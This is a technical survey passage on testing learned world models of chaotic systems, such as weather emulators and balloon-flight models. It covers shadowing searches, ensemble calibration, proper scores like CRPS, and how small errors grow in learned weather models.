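The tilted map's own long-run distribution is exactly right, so it isn't a bad model. Only the argument from shadowing fails, and for small tilts the shadow's statistics are also nearly right. Chandramoorthy and Wang draw bolder conclusions, including that simulations of turbulence may give wrong long-run averages and that tiny interventions might change the climate. They prove their result for one-dimensional maps and conjecture that it extends to chaotic systems in general. For an evaluator, a long shadowing time does not replace a direct check of the model's averages.

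### Training a model to have shadows

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, used shadowing to explain why some networks that predict single steps well produce absurd long rollouts. They trained several kinds of network on 10,000 points from one trajectory of the Lorenz system. One version of each learned only to reduce the squared error of the next step. The other also learned to match the Jacobian of the true step:

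$$\ell_\lambda(x) = \|F_{\mathrm{nn}}(x) - F(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|dF_{\mathrm{nn}}(x) - dF(x)\|^2$$

$F$ is the true step, $F_{\mathrm{nn}}$ the network's step, $d$ marks the Jacobian, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Both versions predicted single steps with comparable accuracy. Park and colleagues then compared long rollouts with the true system using the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

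| Network | Wasserstein distance, squared error only | Wasserstein distance, derivatives matched too | Exponent error, squared error only | Exponent error, derivatives matched too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer network (MLP) | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.01 |
| Residual network | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.05 |

The Lorenz attractor is about 50 units tall, so at a distance of 18.97 the first network's long-run behaviour was nothing like the real system's. Yet its largest exponent was about right, at roughly 0.9, and the error was in the contracting exponent, whose true value is near −14.5. The match in the largest exponent that *Certified World Models* found for single-step networks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Without derivative matching, the residual network's distribution was fairly close to the real one, but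 its exponents were badly wrong.

The theorem behind these experiments has two steps. Park and colleagues first assume that the true system is uniformly hyperbolic and that, along the model's own rollout, the errors in the next state and in the Jacobian both stay small at every step. The shadowing lemma then supplies a true orbit close to the rollout. The second step is a triangle inequality:

$$W(\text{model}, \text{world}) \;\le\; W(\text{model}, \text{shadow}) + W(\text{shadow}, \text{world})$$

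$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between long-run distributions. The first term on the right cannot exceed the shadowing distance. The second term is small only if the shadowing orbit is typical, which the theorem assumes happens with high probability over the starting state.

Much depends on that assumption, and nobody can check it from a record. Park and colleagues list it as a limitation and give an example where it fails. On a tent map with atypical shadows, of the type Chandramoorthy and Wang describe, a network trained with derivatives predicted single steps and Jacobians well but got the statistics and exponents wrong.

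The experiments also gave favourable results outside the theorem's scope, since most of the systems tested are not uniformly hyperbolic. On a 127-variable reduction of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of flame fronts, the best network trained with derivatives got more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents right to within 10 per cent. The best network trained on squared error got two right.

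The method is hard to use with only recorded data, because it needs $dF$, the Jacobian of the real system, which a record of one trajectory does not contain. A developer can compute $dF$ if the data come from a differentiable simulator, though Park and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation for large systems. They also tried a model that learns a distribution over trajectories directly. It reproduced the Lorenz distribution well, but it added randomness to a deterministic system, gave a contracting exponent of about −11.8, and needed around a million samples.

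### Running the test on a record

With a real record, the evaluator looks for a model trajectory near the observed one, as follows:

1. Choose a stretch of the record that played no part in training, fix the tolerance, and feed the model the logged actions.
2. Run the model from the measured state over a short window and add up the squared distances from the record.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the starting state, move the start downhill, and repeat until the sum stops falling. Reject or penalise starts that lie further from the measured state than measurement error can explain.
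4. Lengthen the window and search again, beginning from the start just found.
5. When no start keeps the model within tolerance over the whole window, record the longest time for which any start did.

The evaluator repeats this test from many starting points in the record and reports the distribution of shadowing times, because a model may follow the real trajectory for weeks in calm periods but lose it within a day in every storm.

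Step 4 matters because chaos gives the sum of squared distances many local minima over a long window, and a search that begins with the whole window soon gets stuck in a poor one. Over a short window the sum varies smoothly, and each solution starts the next search near a good minimum. Rounding also limits the length of the window. Steering the doubling map for one more step requires one more binary digit of the starting state, so a search in single precision eventually runs out of digits.

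The meaning of the result depends on the tolerance. Young, Binter and Niehörster distinguish two senses of shadowing for models and observations. In iota-shadowing, which suits a developer looking for faults in the model, the gap between model and record must look like measurement noise. In phi-shadowing, the trajectory need only stay close enough to be useful, so a forecast of rain in the right place counts even if the amount is wrong. This suits the balloon's designers, whose radio link sets the tolerance. The thesis *Nonlinear model evaluation*, which introduced iota-shadowing times as a measure of models, argues that judging a model by root-mean-square forecast error can confuse its sensitivity with its faults, whereas a test based on shadowing will always accept a perfect model.

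A tolerance can also be so loose that every model passes. Suppose the record shows only whether $x$ was in the left or right half of the interval at each step. Under the doubling map, the binary digits of the starting point determine that sequence, so we can choose a starting point that reproduces any record, even a list of coin tosses. An unstable model with many adjustable starting values and few observations to match can pass for the same reason. A sensible control is to test the model on a false record, such as one with the days in the wrong order. If the model shadows the false record almost as long as the real one, its shadowing time is not evidence in its favor.

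### When the search or the test is at fault

Young, Binter and Niehörster studied the measurement itself on a rotating annulus, a laboratory tank in which fluid circulates between a cool inner cylinder and a warm outer one, much as air does between the poles and the tropics. They used one numerical model, MORALS, as both the world and the world model, and added noise to its output to create the observations. Since the model was perfect, it had to have a trajectory that followed the whole record.

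At each observation time, they checked whether the median and the 90th percentile of the gaps between model and record were plausible for pure noise. Repeated checks cause false alarms. If each of the two checks wrongly rejects with probability $p$, a perfect trajectory fails somewhere in the first $n$ observation times with probability

$$r = 1 - (1-p)^{2n}$$

With a threshold of $p = 0.01$ and 100 observation times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent. Keeping the expected number of false alarms below one across 64 runs of 301 observation times each required $p$ below 0.000026. An evaluator who applies a textbook significance test at every step will therefore report short shadowing times even for an excellent model.

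After correcting the threshold, they started runs at different distances from the true state. Each tenfold reduction in distance let a run shadow the record for about 250 seconds longer, which matches the logarithmic growth expected from the formula for the prediction horizon. They used this pattern to choose a distance that should give 2,000 seconds of shadowing, and the median in a new set of runs was 2,090 seconds.

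In those runs they knew the true state and moved away from it. The companion paper had to find good starts from noisy observations alone. Young, Binter and colleagues (2019), in *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part II*, used a method called gradient descent of indeterminism, which adjusts every state in the record at once instead of only the first. Over a record of $w$ steps, it reduces the average squared mismatch $m_i$ between each state and the model's forecast from the state before:

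$$I = \frac{\|m_1\|^2 + \|m_2\|^2 + \dots + \|m_w\|^2}{w}, \qquad m_i = x_i - f(x_{i-1})$$

The sequence starts as the raw observations and moves towards a trajectory of the model. Since each forecast covers only one step, chaos has little time to amplify errors. Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith proved in 2001 that if the model is perfect, every local minimum of $I$ has $I = 0$, so the search cannot get stuck at a sequence that isn't a trajectory, though it can still end at the wrong trajectory.

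In the annulus, the search started from 65 observations whose noise was one third of the natural variability. The distance from the true states fell by a factor of three to four within about ten rounds, then rose again even though the mismatch kept falling. Young and colleagues attribute the rise to using a constant in place of the exact derivatives of MORALS, which they did not have. The best trajectory they started from the improved states shadowed the observations for 80 seconds, about a quarter of the record, whereas the correct shadowing time was the full record.

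A measured shadowing time is therefore only a lower bound, and here it was too short by a factor of about four even though the model had no error. Before attributing a short shadowing time to model error, an evaluator should check that the same search succeeds on artificial data generated by the model.

If the model is imperfect, the mismatch normally can't be reduced to zero, but what remains is useful. Judd and Smith showed in 2004 that treating even a slightly imperfect model as perfect can badly bias the estimated states. They proposed keeping the pseudo-orbit and using its mismatches to represent the model's errors. *The Geometry of Model Error* (Judd, Reynolds and colleagues, 2007) divides such errors into two parts. The first is the displacement of the model's attractor from the observed states, and the second is the error in the direction the model moves from its current state. For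 the balloon, an example of the first is a jet stream at the wrong altitude, and an example of the second is a jet stream that turns the wrong way.

### Estimating the limit without a search

Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, found a cheap way to estimate how closely a model can shadow. Restart the model from each recorded state in turn, run a short forecast each time, and add up the errors as vectors, so that opposite errors cancel. The length of the total is the drift $d(\tau)$ over the time $\tau$. To a first approximation, a trajectory that begins with an error $e(0)$ has the error

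$$e(\tau) \approx M(\tau)\,e(0) + d(\tau)$$

at time $\tau$, where the matrix $M$ describes how the model stretches and shrinks small displacements. The search can choose $e(0)$, but it has to keep both the first error and the last one small. On average, the best it can do is to split the drift between them, which gives the shadow-drift law:

$$r_{\text{shadow}}(\tau) \gtrsim \tfrac12\,|d(\tau)|$$

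The law holds exactly for the rotation that started behind and ended ahead. It assumes that the drift is not systematically aligned with the stretching directions and that the model does not expand volumes, and it works best over short times. It fails for the doubling map, which does expand volumes. With a constant error, the drift grows without limit, while the shadow stays within a single step's error.

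In one of their examples, the real system is the Lorenz system with $r = 28$ and the model is the same system with $r = 28.1$. Of 500 model runs that began within 0.01 of the true state, some were still within 0.01 of it after 0.04 time units, but none were after 0.08. An average small error grows by only 7 per cent in 0.08 time units, so chaos had barely amplified the errors. A parameter error of less than half a per cent was enough to end the shadowing.

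Orrell and colleagues then tested two coarse versions of the European weather centre's model against a finer version, which stood in for the real atmosphere. They measured error with a combined score for wind and temperature. The usual uncertainty in the starting state is about 45 units on this score. Half the drift over two days was 78 to 84 units for the coarser model and 50 to 57 for the less coarse one. A direct search for better starting states reduced the two-day errors only to 114 and 82 units, which agrees with the law. At a tolerance of 45 units, both models stopped shadowing after about a day.

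When they compared the centre's operational model with the estimated real states, the drift accounted for most of the forecast error out to three days. Errors on consecutive days pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so the total grew roughly as the square root of time, as in a random walk, rather than exponentially. They caution that errors in the estimated states could produce a similar curve. The weather models of 2001 are out of date, but the calculation requires only short forecasts and a record to compare them with, and it works for any world model whose states can be compared with measured ones.

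### Thirty days of weather, in hindsight

The most ambitious search of this kind so far used GraphCast, which is differentiable from end to end. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports searches from 732 starts, two for each day of 2020. The record was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Each search began with a two-day window and extended it three days at a time, up to 14 days. Ten days ahead, the adjusted starts reduced the squared error by 86 per cent on average. The reduction ranged from 77 to 91 per cent across the starts.

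Vonich and Hakim extended the window to 32 days for 61 of the dates, which required double-precision arithmetic and about four hours on a large graphics processor for each date. The resulting trajectories resembled the real weather closely enough to be useful for 27.5 days, and the resemblance was statistically detectable for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state.

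Vonich and Hakim took this as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days, twice the traditional limit. They define predictability as the time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error. By that definition, the doubling map with small errors at every step is predictable forever, although any forecast of it fails within $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ steps. A starting state that leads to the right weather 30 days later can exist even if no one can find it in time.

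The search depends on hindsight because its gradient is calculated from the weather of the following weeks. The adjustments had little in common from one day to the next, and those for pressure, temperature and wind lost most of their correlation within a day and a half. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to each starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent over 30 days.

Pangu-Weather improved far less than GraphCast when given the same adjusted starting conditions. Its gain peaked at 21 per cent on day four, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent. Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two time points that GraphCast uses as input, leaves out vertical wind, and works on a finer grid. But the result still casts doubt on whether the adjustments mainly brought the starting conditions closer to the real atmosphere, because another good model should then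 have gained more from them.

### How an adjusted start hides model error

The doubling map illustrates the problem. Suppose the world doubles exactly and the model adds a constant bias, $x \mapsto 2x + b \bmod 1$. If the model starts from the true state $y_0$, its error roughly doubles at every step. If it starts from $y_0 - b$, it stays exactly $b$ below the truth, because $2(y_n - b) + b = y_{n+1} - b$. The search will find this second start, which gives an excellent fit with only a small correction to the measurement. But the measurement was perfect, so the whole correction comes from the model's bias.

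A second model, with bias $c$, can be tested from the same adjusted start. Its best start is $y_0 - c$, so it begins $|c - b|$ away from that point, and the gap doubles at every step. The second model does worse than it would have from the true start if the two biases have opposite signs, but it does as well as the first model if they are equal, in which case the comparison is uninformative.

In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim found that correcting the starting state and correcting the model's weights reduced error about equally. They also tried both corrections together, varying the penalty on each to shift the correction from almost entirely in the weights to almost entirely in the starting state. Across this range, the error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface fell by 74 to 80 per cent, so the fit was almost equally good however they divided the correction.

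They then used Pangu-Weather to check each proposed change to the starting state, and put improvements that helped only GraphCast into GraphCast's weights. In the five-day stage of the search, 17 per cent of the proposals changed the starting state, 45 per cent changed the weights, and the rest did neither. The gap between the two models' gains from the adjusted starting state alone narrowed from 64 percentage points to 10. With both corrections applied, GraphCast's error still fell by 75 per cent, so most of the improvement that the check had kept out of the starting state came from the weights instead.

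Passing the judge does not prove that the new starts are close to the real atmosphere. Both models learned from ERA5 and may share its biases, which would go unnoticed, just as equal values of $b$ and $c$ would. On half of the dates, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were better from the ungated search's starts than from the gated ones, provided that Vonich and Hakim stopped the ungated search early enough. The weight corrections are also hard to interpret as a description of GraphCast's faults, since without the matching start they made the day-five forecast 9 per cent worse. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their own interpretation of the 30-day result, and they leave open where the boundary lies between real shadowing and overfitting to one trajectory.

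An evaluator can use the method for a robot or a balloon by training a second world model with a different design, preferably on different data, and running it from the starting states found for the first model.

### One record, one set of actions

Unlike a weather model, an agent's world model takes actions as input. The search replays the actions in the log, so its result holds only for those actions. Suppose the logged balloons never descended below 18 kilometres. A model with absurd winds below that height would shadow every logged flight as well as a correct model would, but it would give the designers wrong predictions about any rule that sends the balloon lower. Even at familiar heights, the log records only the response to the action the old controller chose in each situation, not how the balloon would have responded to the alternatives.

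The designers are comparing a rule that reacts to drift at once with a rule that waits. If they have flown only the first, their records can show that the model can follow flights under that rule, but not that it would follow flights under the second. To get a meaningful shadowing time for the waiting rule, they need at least some flights that use it or that change altitude at random.

The test also shows only that the model can produce the flights that took place, given a suitable start. The model may produce many others that the real wind would never allow, and a planner that compares simulated flights will encounter those too.

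## Scoring forecasts made as probabilities

A planner that compares simulated flights needs an estimate of how likely each one is. If 30 of 100 simulated flights carry the balloon out of radio range by day five, the model's forecast is a 30 per cent chance. Over many such forecasts, the real balloon should be out of range about 30 per cent of the time. Forecasters use the term "reliability" for this agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A single flight can neither confirm nor refute a 30 per cent forecast, so testing reliability requires many forecasts and their outcomes.

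### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of forecasts made with different starting states, random draws or models, and treated as a probability distribution. The kind of uncertainty it represents depends on which of these varies.

Forecasters can represent uncertainty about the present state by running a model from several slightly different starting states. The European weather centre, ECMWF, does this with 50 copies of its physics-based model. Some of the differences between the starting states follow the fastest-growing errors, and others reflect uncertainty in the observations (Cheon, 2026, *Sonny-ENS*).

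Random draws inside the model represent what its input leaves undetermined, such as gusts between sensors. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google weather model that draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step and feeds them to layers throughout the network. Two forecasts from the same starting state therefore take different paths.

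A set of separately trained models represents epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the dynamics that remains after training on limited data. FGN uses four networks, each trained starting from different random weights, and each network produces 14 of the 56 ensemble members.

Varying only the starting states of a learned model often produces an ensemble with too little spread, because a deterministic network maps nearby inputs to nearly identical outputs. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues note this problem in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026). They made ensembles from four trained networks by multiplying the weights by random factors close to one.

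To test an agent's world model against a past flight, the evaluator should run that flight's policy inside each ensemble member instead of replaying the logged actions. A controller that climbs whenever the balloon drifts chooses its climbs in response to the wind it meets. Replaying those climbs in other winds could scatter the balloon far more widely than real flights do, which would make even a perfect model appear to have too much spread.

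### Rank histograms and spread

If the ensemble members and the outcome are draws from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the $M+1$ positions among the $M$ sorted members. The evaluator counts how often it falls in each position over many forecasts and plots the counts as a rank histogram, which should be flat. A U shape means the ensemble is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. If the outcomes contain measurement noise, the evaluator must add similar noise to the members, or a perfect ensemble will look too narrow.

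In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the rank histogram was close to flat one day ahead. The lowest and highest positions together held 3.1 to 5.5 per cent of outcomes, compared with 4 per cent for a calibrated ensemble.

The spread of the members should also match the error of their mean. Suppose the members $x_i$ and the outcome $y$ are independent draws with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome's squared distance from the centre of the distribution averages $\sigma^2$, and that of the ensemble mean $\bar x$ averages $\sigma^2/M$. Adding the two gives

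$$\mathbb{E}(\bar x-y)^2=\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,s^2,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^M (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

Evaluators usually report the ratio of the square root of the right-hand side to the square root of the left-hand side, which should equal 1. Without the factor $1+1/M$, a perfect three-member ensemble would seem to have 13 per cent too little spread.

*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports ratios within 4 per cent of 1 from the third day on. Removing either of two design components left the ensemble too narrow, even though it was trained with an ensemble score, so an evaluator cannot assume that training with such a score produces calibrated forecasts.

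Both tests average over many forecasts, which can hide errors that cancel. An ensemble with the same spread every day can have a ratio of 1 and still be too wide in calm weather and too narrow before storms. To check for this, the evaluator can group the forecasts by predicted spread and repeat the comparison within each group.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, combines accuracy and spread in one number, and lower is better. For a forecast with cumulative distribution $F$, it is

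$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

where $\mathbf 1[z\ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, this equals

$$\frac1M\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second term gives credit for spread. Without this term, the best ensemble would put every member at the median.

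For members 1, 2 and 3 and an outcome of 2.5, the distances to the outcome are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.833. The distances between members, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to 8, so the second term is $8/18$, or 0.444. The score is the average minus the second term, or 0.389.

This formula favours large ensembles. If the members come from the correct distribution, the average score is $1+1/M$ times that of an infinite ensemble. The fair CRPS corrects for this by replacing $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$. In the example, the second term becomes $8/12$ and the score falls to 0.167.

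The correction assumes the members are independent draws. Alet and colleagues kept the ordinary formula when evaluating FGN because taking an equal number of members from each network breaks this assumption. The fair version also has a weakness as a training target: if every member but one equals the outcome, the score is zero no matter how far away the last member is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a learned ensemble from ECMWF, uses an "almost fair" version to avoid this kind of problem.

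### What makes a score proper

A score is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the distribution they believe. If $Q$ is the true distribution and $S$ a score for which lower is better, then for every other forecast $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,S(Q,y)\le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,S(P,y)$$

The score is strictly proper if only $Q$ reaches the minimum.

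Suppose the chance of a storm is 70 per cent, and let $y$ be 1 if it comes and 0 if not. If a forecast probability $f$ is scored by its distance $|f-y|$, the expected score is $0.7(1-f)+0.3f$, which is lowest at $f=1$, so a forecaster would do best to announce the storm as certain. The squared distance $(f-y)^2$, known as the Brier score, has its lowest expected value at $f=0.7$. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the Brier score over every possible threshold of the forecast quantity, is also strictly proper.

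At long range, squared error is useless for ranking models because a constant forecast of the mean beats a perfect model. A proper score reverses this ranking. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the constant forecast has an average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) of about $0.80\sigma$ at long range, while a large ensemble from the perfect model has about $0.56\sigma$.

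### Reliable and useless

Forecasting the archive's long-run distribution every day also gives a CRPS of $0.56\sigma$ at long range. This forecast has a flat rank histogram and the right spread, but it does not distinguish one day from another. Evaluators therefore report a skill score, $1-\mathrm{CRPS}/\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{archive}}$, which is zero for a forecast that only matches the archive. In tests by Adamov and colleagues, the best ensemble had a skill of 0.58 at five days and 0.26 at ten. By fifteen days, every ensemble's skill had fallen towards zero.

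Forecasts made as probabilities can therefore be tested further ahead than exact predictions, but only up to a limit. Ten weeks ahead, even a perfect ensemble forecast of the wind at noon is no better than the archive. The designers also can't use a past record of balloon positions to choose between their two rules, because it gives the same distribution for both.

### Scoring several quantities together

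A model can score as well as possible on each day separately and still get the sequence of days wrong. Suppose the wind is strong (1) or weak (0) with equal chance, and stays the same for two days. Model A puts half its ensemble members at (0,0) and half at (1,1), which is correct. Model B draws each day independently, so it puts a quarter of its members at each of the four combinations. With large ensembles, both models have a CRPS of 0.25 on each day. But model B gives two strong days in a row a probability of 25 per cent, when the true probability is 50 per cent. If two such days are enough to lose the balloon, model B underestimates that risk by half.

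The energy score extends the CRPS to whole sequences by treating each one as a vector:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac1M\sum_i\|x_i-y\|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

Model A's expected energy score is 0.354 and model B's is 0.427. The variogram score instead compares differences between components, which here are days:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p=\sum_{j<k}\Big(|y_j-y_k|^p-\frac1M\sum_i|x_{i,j}-x_{i,k}|^p\Big)^2$$

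The power $p$ is often 0.5. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 0.25. This score uses only differences, so it is unchanged by an error that shifts both days equally, such as a forecast wind that is always too strong by the same amount. That error does change the energy score, so it makes sense to compute both.

A more direct check is to calculate the quantity that matters, such as hours within radio range over ten days, for each ensemble member and then score it with the CRPS. Alet and colleagues similarly scored averages and maxima over regions. Their model, FGN, improved on GenCast, an earlier Google ensemble, by 8.7 per cent for averages and 7.5 per cent for maxima, although its training scored each location separately. They suggest that FGN learned realistic patterns because the same 32 random numbers affect the whole globe.

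The weight-perturbed ensembles of Adamov and colleagues gave the opposite result. Ten days ahead, the spread at individual locations was within about 11 per cent of the correct value, but the spread of the whole-map average was too large by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 in three of the four models. Each member used one set of altered weights throughout, which pushed its entire map in the same direction.

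### From probabilities to decisions

Suppose an operator can pay a cost $C$ to avoid a possible loss $L$. Acting costs $C$ for certain, and not acting costs $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful event. The operator should therefore act when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose climbing away from a storm uses 2 units of the balloon's battery charge, and being caught in one uses 10. The operator should climb when the probability of a storm exceeds 0.2. Over 100 days, a reliable ensemble gives a probability of 0.6 on 20 days and 0.05 on the other 80, so about 12 storms come on the high-risk days and 4 on the others. Climbing on the high-risk days uses 40 units, and the 4 storms on the other days drain another 40, for a total of 80.

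The archive forecast, 0.16 every day, is also reliable, but it never reaches the threshold, so the operator never climbs and loses 160 units. With perfect foresight, the operator would lose 32. Relative economic value measures how much of the possible saving a forecast achieves. For the ensemble, this is $(160-80)/(160-32)$, or about 63 per cent. If the operator lost 7 units per climb instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.7, and the same ensemble would be worth no more than the archive forecast.

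The rule assumes that acting does not change the probability of the event. But a balloon that climbs meets different winds, so a planner needs a separate ensemble for each action it considers. Weather data alone cannot show whether those ensembles are right.

### How good learned weather ensembles are

The largest body of evidence on learned ensembles comes from weather forecasting, where they now lead on most standard scores. According to Cheon, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. FGN then had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9 per cent of such combinations, by 6.5 per cent on average. ECMWF's own learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, went into daily operation on 1 July 2025 with 51 members (ECMWF newsletter, 2025). According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the learned ensemble outperforms the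 physics-based one on most measures of accuracy and reliability.

This performance no longer requires much computing. Cheon trained three small networks in 2.7 days on a single graphics processor. FGN took 490 processor-days, though the processors differ. The resulting ensemble, Sonny-ENS, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96 per cent of comparisons for 2022 and GenCast on 69 per cent. FGN's average CRPS was still 6.3 per cent lower than that of Sonny-ENS. Sonny-ENS had an advantage at short range because it started from the ERA5 reconstruction, which also served as the truth, whereas its competitors started from operational estimates. When Cheon started it from an operational estimate, its score was 9 to 14 per cent worse on the first day but less than 1.5 per cent worse after day ten.

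The ensemble with the best score may not have the best spread. At five days, AIFS ENS had the best score in the comparison by Adamov and colleagues, even though its spread was 18 per cent too small. A version of the single-forecast AIFS with perturbed weights had almost exactly the right spread but a worse score. A user who needs trustworthy probabilities should check calibration separately, and can often improve it by adjusting the spread afterwards.

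### How small errors grow in learned weather models

An ensemble that is well calibrated at today's level of uncertainty may not respond correctly to better measurements. In the atmosphere, very small errors first grow fast in storm clouds, then spread to larger scales. In a 2023 pilot study, Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather lacked this rapid early growth, and that its forecasts implied no limit to how far ahead the weather could be predicted from good enough measurements.

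Selz and Craig's follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six learned models, including GraphCast and GenCast. They started each from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared the results with a physics-based model fine enough to simulate storm clouds. None of the learned models consistently reproduced how these small differences grew in the physics-based model. Some showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on the type of processor.

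*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested models designed to produce ensembles. In AIFS ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM, the differences between members moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The models had trouble reproducing the rapid growth at small scales, though the evidence for this is clearest for NeuralGCM. At wavelengths near 400 kilometres, its spread began more than ten times too small and did not catch up. The other three began with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread had already reached its ceiling, so theirs had little room to grow. Both studies started all their forecasts on a single date in June 2021.

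Selz and Craig suspected that the training data caused the problem. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced it to data that leave out small and fast motions. They also tested Pangu-Weather's four published networks, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The team does not call this faster growth the real butterfly effect, because ERA5 itself lacks the smallest motions.

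At larger scales, the spread of a learned ensemble can grow in the right places. Cheon found that the randomness in Sonny-ENS enters mainly in the tropics, but the spread grows fastest in the mid-latitude storm tracks. A map of this growth correlated at 0.91 with a standard measure of how unstable the real atmosphere is.

The missing growth may matter little for present forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it dominates only when errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of their current size. But anyone who used a model without this growth to decide whether to buy much better sensors would overestimate how much the sensors would improve forecasts.

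### When training for a good score damages the dynamics

Training a model on a probabilistic score can make its dynamics worse. Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, define the gap in their title as a training step that improves the score and increases the error in the learned dynamics. Their main example is the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Omega$, this score is

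$$\tfrac12\log\det\Omega+\tfrac12(y-\mu)^\top\Omega^{-1}(y-\mu)+\text{const}$$

The first term grows with the volume of the forecast distribution, and the second with the distance of the outcome relative to the spread. Chaos raises the first term by stretching the distribution, so training can lower the score by making the model less chaotic. Herz and colleagues call this core collapse. It happens because a Gaussian approximation overstates the spread of a long rollout, and it would not happen with an exact likelihood and a correct form of model. On a noisy tent map, this error gave a gentler slope a better score than the true slope.

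Training can also enlarge the model's noise terms until they hide errors in its dynamics, which Herz and colleagues call noise masking. They call it blind uncertainty when a model's spread is right on average but does not vary with how unstable the current state is.

Herz and colleagues produced all three failures on a noisy Lorenz-96 system with 20 variables, starting from the same pretrained networks. They trained some versions on rollouts of several steps without correction, and others with filtering, which corrects the state with each observation before predicting the next. Within each group, the spread followed the stretching in the learned dynamics in some versions and was independent of it in others. KAFFEE, their proposed method, combines filtering with a spread that follows the dynamics. In another version, they froze the dynamics and fitted only the noise.

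| Training | CRPS | Match with true growth of uncertainty | Error in total stretching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dynamics, noise fitted | 0.545 | 0.28 | 2.77 |
| Rollouts, spread ignores dynamics (noise masking) | 1.527 | 0.00 | 4.87 |
| Rollouts, spread follows dynamics (core collapse) | 0.956 | 0.32 | 4.87 |
| Filtering, spread ignores dynamics (blind uncertainty) | 0.569 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
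| Filtering, spread follows dynamics (KAFFEE) | 0.551 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The match is measured by rank correlation. The total stretching rate is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, and an error of 4.87 in this rate means the learned dynamics no longer stretch in any direction.

The CRPS on new data revealed the fault in both models trained on rollouts, so that fault would mainly mislead a developer who watches only the training score. It did not reveal the other faults. The frozen model had the best CRPS of all, although the error in its stretching rate was more than half the true total. The model with blind uncertainty scored almost as well as KAFFEE.

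Herz and colleagues also adapted DynaMix, a pretrained model of dynamical systems, to 13 chaotic systems. Training it on rollouts, with a spread that followed the dynamics, raised the error in its long-run distribution by 30 per cent, while KAFFEE raised it by 1 per cent. But on the three-variable Lorenz system, the pretrained dynamics were already accurate, and freezing them worked better than KAFFEE.

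An evaluator needs the real system's Jacobians to measure how closely the model's uncertainty growth matches the true growth. Without them, the evaluator can still turn off the model's noise and check whether its rollouts remain chaotic.

### Comparing AI and physics-based climate ensembles

Disagreement among trained models can understate the uncertainty they share, because they are often trained on the same record. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI climate models from the intercomparison project AIMIP with five physics-based ones over 1979–2014. It separates the variance between runs of one model, which reflects chaos, from the variance between the averages of different models, which reflects uncertainty about the dynamics.

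For monthly temperature over land, the variance between runs was 2.37 K² in the AI models and 2.84 K² in the physics-based ones. The two groups differed far more in the variance between models, which was 0.73 K² for the AI models and 2.18 K² for the physics-based ones. Landsberg and colleagues think the AI models agree so closely because they all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. In a separate analysis, two other AI models that generate states by diffusion had a much lower variance between runs, 0.91 K².

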